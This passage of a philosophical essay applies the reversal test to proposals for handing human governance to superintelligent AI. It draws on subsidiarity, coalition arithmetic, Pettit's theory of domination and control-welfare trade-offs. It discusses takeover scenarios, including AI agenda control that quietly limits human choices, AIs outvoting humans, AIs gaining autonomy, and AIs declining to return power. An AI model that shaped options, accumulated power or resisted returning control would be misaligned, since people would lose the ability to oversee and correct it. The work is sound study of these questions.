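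Passing the test doesn't show that she is right about a handover. A handover would be a very large decrease in agency, and the test gives less definite results for large changes. A supporter of handover can agree that people now have too little control over their governments and still think that society would be better run if they had almost none.

### Defending today's amount

A humanist might instead think that people have about the right amount of control. She may dislike the idea of people directing the weather or choosing their grandchildren's characters as much as she dislikes a handover. She then bears the full burden of proving that the current amount is about right.

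She could appeal to the limits of human comprehension. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government assume that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds. A diligent citizen can follow a judge's 200-page opinion because they think in the same way. Rost distinguishes reasoning that people can't follow because they lack the tools to inspect it from reasoning that they couldn't follow even if they saw all of it. Better tools would solve only the first problem.

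People therefore have a reason to keep their affairs simple enough to follow. But if societies shrank to the size of a village, people would lose things that only large societies can provide, such as vaccines. There may well be a best scale somewhere in between, but this gives no reason to think the world is at that scale now.

People already rely sometimes on reasoning they can't inspect. In 2016, Wisconsin's supreme court let judges use COMPAS, a program that estimates an offender's risk of committing another crime, even though its developer kept the method secret. The court required only that judges be warned about the program's limitations. Someone who values comprehension should want judges to have more than a warning, so she isn't defending the status quo. If people became more intelligent, they could direct larger affairs, so the best scale for those affairs would change too.

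She could also appeal to the size of communities. Under the principle of subsidiarity, an authority should make a decision only if no authority closer to the people affected can make it effectively. A town can run its own parks but can't stop a pandemic. Rost adds that communities may have reason to govern themselves even when a higher authority would do it better. This addition matters for superintelligence because, without it, a machine that did everything better than any human institution would have a claim to every decision.

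Subsidiarity gives reasons against moving a decision too far up or too far down. But many of today's borders came from wars, royal marriages and treaties, and it would be a coincidence if these had put every decision at the right level. Governments still argue about which level is right. In 2012, twelve national parliaments in the European Union used a procedure for enforcing subsidiarity to challenge a proposed law on the right to collective action. The European Commission withdrew the proposal, though it cited a lack of political support.

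A humanist who defends the amount of control people have today must also decide whether they should regain the control they have already lost. Villages that once grew their own food now depend on world markets. Elected governments have let central banks set interest rates, and most patients do what their doctors advise. Bentham's Bulldog counts electing representatives as a kind of handover, and says that each generation hands society over to the next. If the humanist approves of all these losses but thinks any further loss would be bad, she needs to explain why the acceptable amount of loss is exactly the amount that has already happened. Agar's limit of what is "currently possible" has a similar weakness.

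Her best explanation is that people can take back much of what they have delegated. Legislators can see whether a central bank has met its inflation target, and if it hasn't, they can replace its leaders or change its mandate. They would have no such power after a handover. This is a good reason to refuse a handover, but not a reason to prefer today's amount of control. By the same reasoning, people could delegate far more than they do now, provided they could reverse it. The reasoning also counts against existing arrangements that people can't leave, such as the world economy, which a small country can hardly leave.

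People later recovered some of the control they had lost, as when colonies became independent, and few people now regret it. A humanist who is glad of this, and would like other peoples to govern themselves too, probably wants people to have more agency than they have today.

Familiar delegations may also be easier to judge than new ones. Bostrom and Ord say that their test may change fewer minds about economic policy than about changes to human beings. They suggest that people may be less biased about economic policy because they have more experience of changing it. If so, people's views about central banks deserve more trust than their views about superintelligence, which nobody has lived with.

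### Is there any more agency to have?

A humanist may reply that nobody can ask her to accept more agency, because no more is available. Suppose what matters is the share of major decisions that people direct. For most of history no machine could make such decisions, so one might say the human share was 100%.

The argument from coincidence fails at the end of a scale. In the middle of a smooth curve, peaks are rare because they need a slope of exactly zero. At the upper end, where nothing lies beyond, the value is a local optimum whenever the curve rises towards it. For example, let s be the human share of major decisions, between 0 and 1, and suppose that

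V(s) = 10s

The slope is 10 everywhere and never zero, yet the best value is s = 1. If we knew only that the curve was as likely to rise as to fall near the end, the chance that the end was a local optimum would be one half, not close to zero.

Wanting to keep a share at 100% is not always status quo bias. If surgeons at a hospital have always operated on the correct leg, nobody calls them biased for wanting to keep doing so. Similarly, the humanist has no coincidence to explain between the current human share and the best one. She still needs a reason to think that value keeps rising until that share reaches 100%, and supporters of handover would deny that it does.

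A share has a real upper limit, so this is better than calling the absence of superintelligences the bottom of a scale. The word "major" could still allow a similar trick. If she stopped counting each kind of decision as major once machines had taken it over, the human share would stay at 100% for ever. She should say in advance which decisions she means, such as going to war, setting budgets and sentencing criminals.

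The defender can reply that people have never directed everything important. Suppose 100 events shape a country's year. People deliberately decide 40 of them, such as the budget. Markets determine 35, including which factories close. Another 15, such as a drought, result from chance, and the last 10 follow from old rules that hardly anyone can change. The human share is then 40%, and could rise. Most individuals have almost no part even in those 40. If the humanist wants the human share to rise, she passes the test as someone who wants more agency. If she doesn't, she has to explain why 40% is the right share.

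A humanist might answer that markets and constitutions are human too, because they consist of choices people have made. But if unintended results count as human direction, a gradual slide into dependence on AI might count as well, since people would have chosen every step.

Boudreaux and the mathematician Alvin Moon, also at RAND, have modelled this kind of slide using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. Their model tracks how many humans and how many AIs are in the coalitions that can settle a question.

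A made-up committee of five shows why coalitions matter. Any three members can pass a motion, so there are ten possible winning trios.

| AI members | Human share of seats | Winning trios with only humans |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10 |
| 1 | 80% | 4 |
| 2 | 60% | 1 |
| 3 | 40% | 0 |

With two AIs on the committee, people still hold most of the seats, but they can pass a motion without an AI's vote only if all three agree. With three AIs, people can't pass a motion on their own, and the AIs can outvote them.

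People could also keep every seat and still lose control. One way this might happen is what RAND calls agenda control, where an AI casts no vote but chooses which options people see. If it showed the committee three of 50 possible plans, the members would never learn about the other 47. *Types of Handoff to AIs* gives a related example of a child king who trusts his Grand Vizier to run the kingdom. The king's word is still law, but anyone who wants to know whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour should study the Vizier's mind.

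A humanist who says that people still direct 100% of major decisions therefore has to check that people's control is real. RAND suggests tracking how often people override an AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles.

The human share of major decisions can also fall without anyone losing control. Bales points out in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that AI systems gaining vast power doesn't automatically mean that people lose theirs. Bentham's Bulldog proposes a compromise in which humans keep the solar system and AIs decide what happens in the rest of the universe. The human share would then be tiny, although people would still control everything they control today. Someone who objects to this must value the share for its own sake, or fear that the AIs could one day take the solar system too.

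### Having no master

That fear would make sense even if the AIs never acted on their power. The philosopher Philip Pettit belongs to the republican tradition in political philosophy, which holds that people are free only if nobody dominates them. In his account, one agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in certain choices that the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if the person who suffers it has no control over it. A horse whose rider lets it wander is not free, because the rider can pull on the reins at any moment.

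Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this account to superintelligence. He argues that even a friendly superintelligence that asked people what they wanted and listened carefully would dominate them, because nothing but its own wishes would stop it from harming them. Citizens can ultimately check a government's power by overthrowing it, but Sparrow doubts that they could overthrow a superintelligence. He also uses Pettit's eyeball test, which free people pass if they can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. People at a superintelligence's mercy might instead try to please it, as dogs try to please their owners.

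If a person either has a master or doesn't, having a master is not a continuous parameter, so the reversal test doesn't apply. A free woman who refuses to become a slave doesn't have to explain why her current degree of freedom is the best one.

However, Pettit says "to the extent that", and he holds that non-domination can vary in both intensity and extent. An employee whose boss can dismiss her on a whim is more dominated than one who can appeal to a tribunal. *Digital Domination* (2025) applies Pettit's theory to AI and proposes "antipower" as the remedy, meaning power that people hold in return over those who govern them. People can have more or less antipower, so one can ask whether less domination than today would be better. Anyone who shares Pettit's view will say yes and so pass the test.

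Unlike the employee, humanity as a whole has no other agent with power over it, unless there is a God, so domination from outside is at zero and can't fall. This endpoint is firmer than the one for the human share of decisions. Droughts and market crashes leave people without full control, but a drought is nobody's decision and doesn't give anyone power over them.

A society could lose control of its decisions without being dominated. *Types of Handoff to AIs* describes a scenario in which AIs make all the important decisions while other AIs and human monitors watch them very closely. If the monitors could always stop the decision-making AIs, those AIs would not dominate anyone. People could also be dominated while still making most of their own political decisions. Under Alexander's Night Watchman, they would make those decisions only because a far more powerful machine let them.

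Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, objects that Sparrow's argument also applies to God, who could interfere in people's choices and whom they could neither control nor overthrow. Anyone who accepts the argument should therefore hope that God doesn't exist. Luck thinks that people who would like there to be a God should give up the assumption that they ought to want complete freedom, and should want "optimal" freedom instead. This is as much freedom as they can have while leaving someone able to interfere when that is the right thing to do.

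Luck supports this with a story about a decadent future humanity that decides to wipe out alien civilisations to protect its luxury. A superintelligence that could never act against human interests would let this happen, but one that could act against them would step in. Luck prefers the second machine. He also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus's argument that children are better off with parents who have some power to dominate them.

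The comparison with God will not persuade an atheist who is glad that nobody rules the universe. The comparison with parents is also limited, as Luck partly concedes, because children need a kind of care that adults do not. But the story about the aliens shows that freedom from domination isn't the only thing that matters, since few people would let humanity commit mass murder to preserve that freedom. Luck does not claim that building a friendly superintelligence would be good, and is not confident that it would be the right kind of agent to hold such power.

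A superintelligence might also free people from other masters. Luck quotes Pettit's remark that perhaps only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures, or whatever" could keep up the kind of republic he describes. A machine that restrained violent husbands, corrupt officials and bullying employers would remove much of the domination people suffer now. People would then have one master instead of several, but it would be far stronger, and nobody could restrain it.

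Republicans usually respond to domination by reforming institutions, for example by limiting an official's powers or making it easier to remove her. Rost thinks this would not work if the domination came from a permanent gap in ability, because no institutional reform would close the gap. Several superintelligences with different goals might check one another, and Rost considers this worth studying. But the subjects of three rival kings are not free unless they have some power over at least one of them.

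Sparrow does not treat freedom as absolute. He allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, though he thinks the benefits would have to be spectacular.

### Control against welfare

Once people weigh freedom against other benefits, the reversal test can't tell them how much weight to give it. Suppose that a society's value depends on how much control people have over it and how well their lives go:

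value = a × control + b × welfare

Here a and b are the weights someone gives to the two goods. Suppose human rule scores 1 for control and 0.5 for welfare, while a handover scores 0.2 for control and 1 for welfare.

| Weights (a and b) | Human rule | Handover |
|---|---|---|
| 60 and 40 | 80 | 52 |
| 20 and 80 | 60 | 84 |

Teslo might choose something like the first pair of weights, and Alexander something like the second. Both pairs pass the reversal test, because anyone who holds either would prefer more control and more welfare to the present amounts. Teslo and Alexander disagree only about how much of one good to give up for the other, and the test applies to one parameter at a time. If the weights add up to 100, human rule scores higher whenever the weight on control is above about 38.

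People could lose agency without losing well-being. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) argues that very capable AIs with traits that people admire in one another, such as self-confidence and the pursuit of excellence, would gain more autonomy and more potential to control people. These AIs might never try to reduce human well-being, so someone who cared only about well-being would have no reason to call this outcome a catastrophe in itself.

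The choice also depends on how large the gain in welfare could be. With weights of 60 and 40, a handover would win if its welfare score were above 1.7 instead of 1. Bentham's Bulldog expects a vastly larger gain, because conscious digital minds might one day enormously outnumber people, and AIs would be more likely than humans to take their interests seriously. On this view, a handover might greatly benefit billions of digital minds for every person who lost a vote. A humanist can doubt that digital minds will be conscious, or that only a handover would protect them. But if she accepts both claims, she has to give control an enormous weight or deny that it can be traded against welfare in this way.

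The plan to leave people the solar system would partly avoid the choice. If it scored 0.9 for control and 1 for welfare, it would be worth 94 with the first pair of weights and 98 with the second, so both people would prefer it to the other options. The plan would not satisfy Sparrow, though, because people would keep the solar system only as long as the AIs allowed it.

Status quo bias may still affect the weights, and a humanist can check for this by imagining that the handover has already happened. If her weights are 60 and 40, she should want to return to human rule even though welfare would fall by half. Supporters of handover can ask themselves the opposite question. If either side would prefer whichever society already existed, that preference comes partly from bias or a conservatism like Cohen's.

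Many people will not know which weights are right. If someone thinks the two pairs are equally likely, human rule has an expected value of 70 and a handover 68. But a society that kept human rule could still choose a handover later if it came to think the second pair was right. That option raises the expected value of keeping human rule to 82, minus anything lost by waiting. Returning to human rule after a handover might be impossible. RAND gives three reasons: the AIs would have to agree to return power, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AIs from every institution that had come to depend on them would be costly and complicated.
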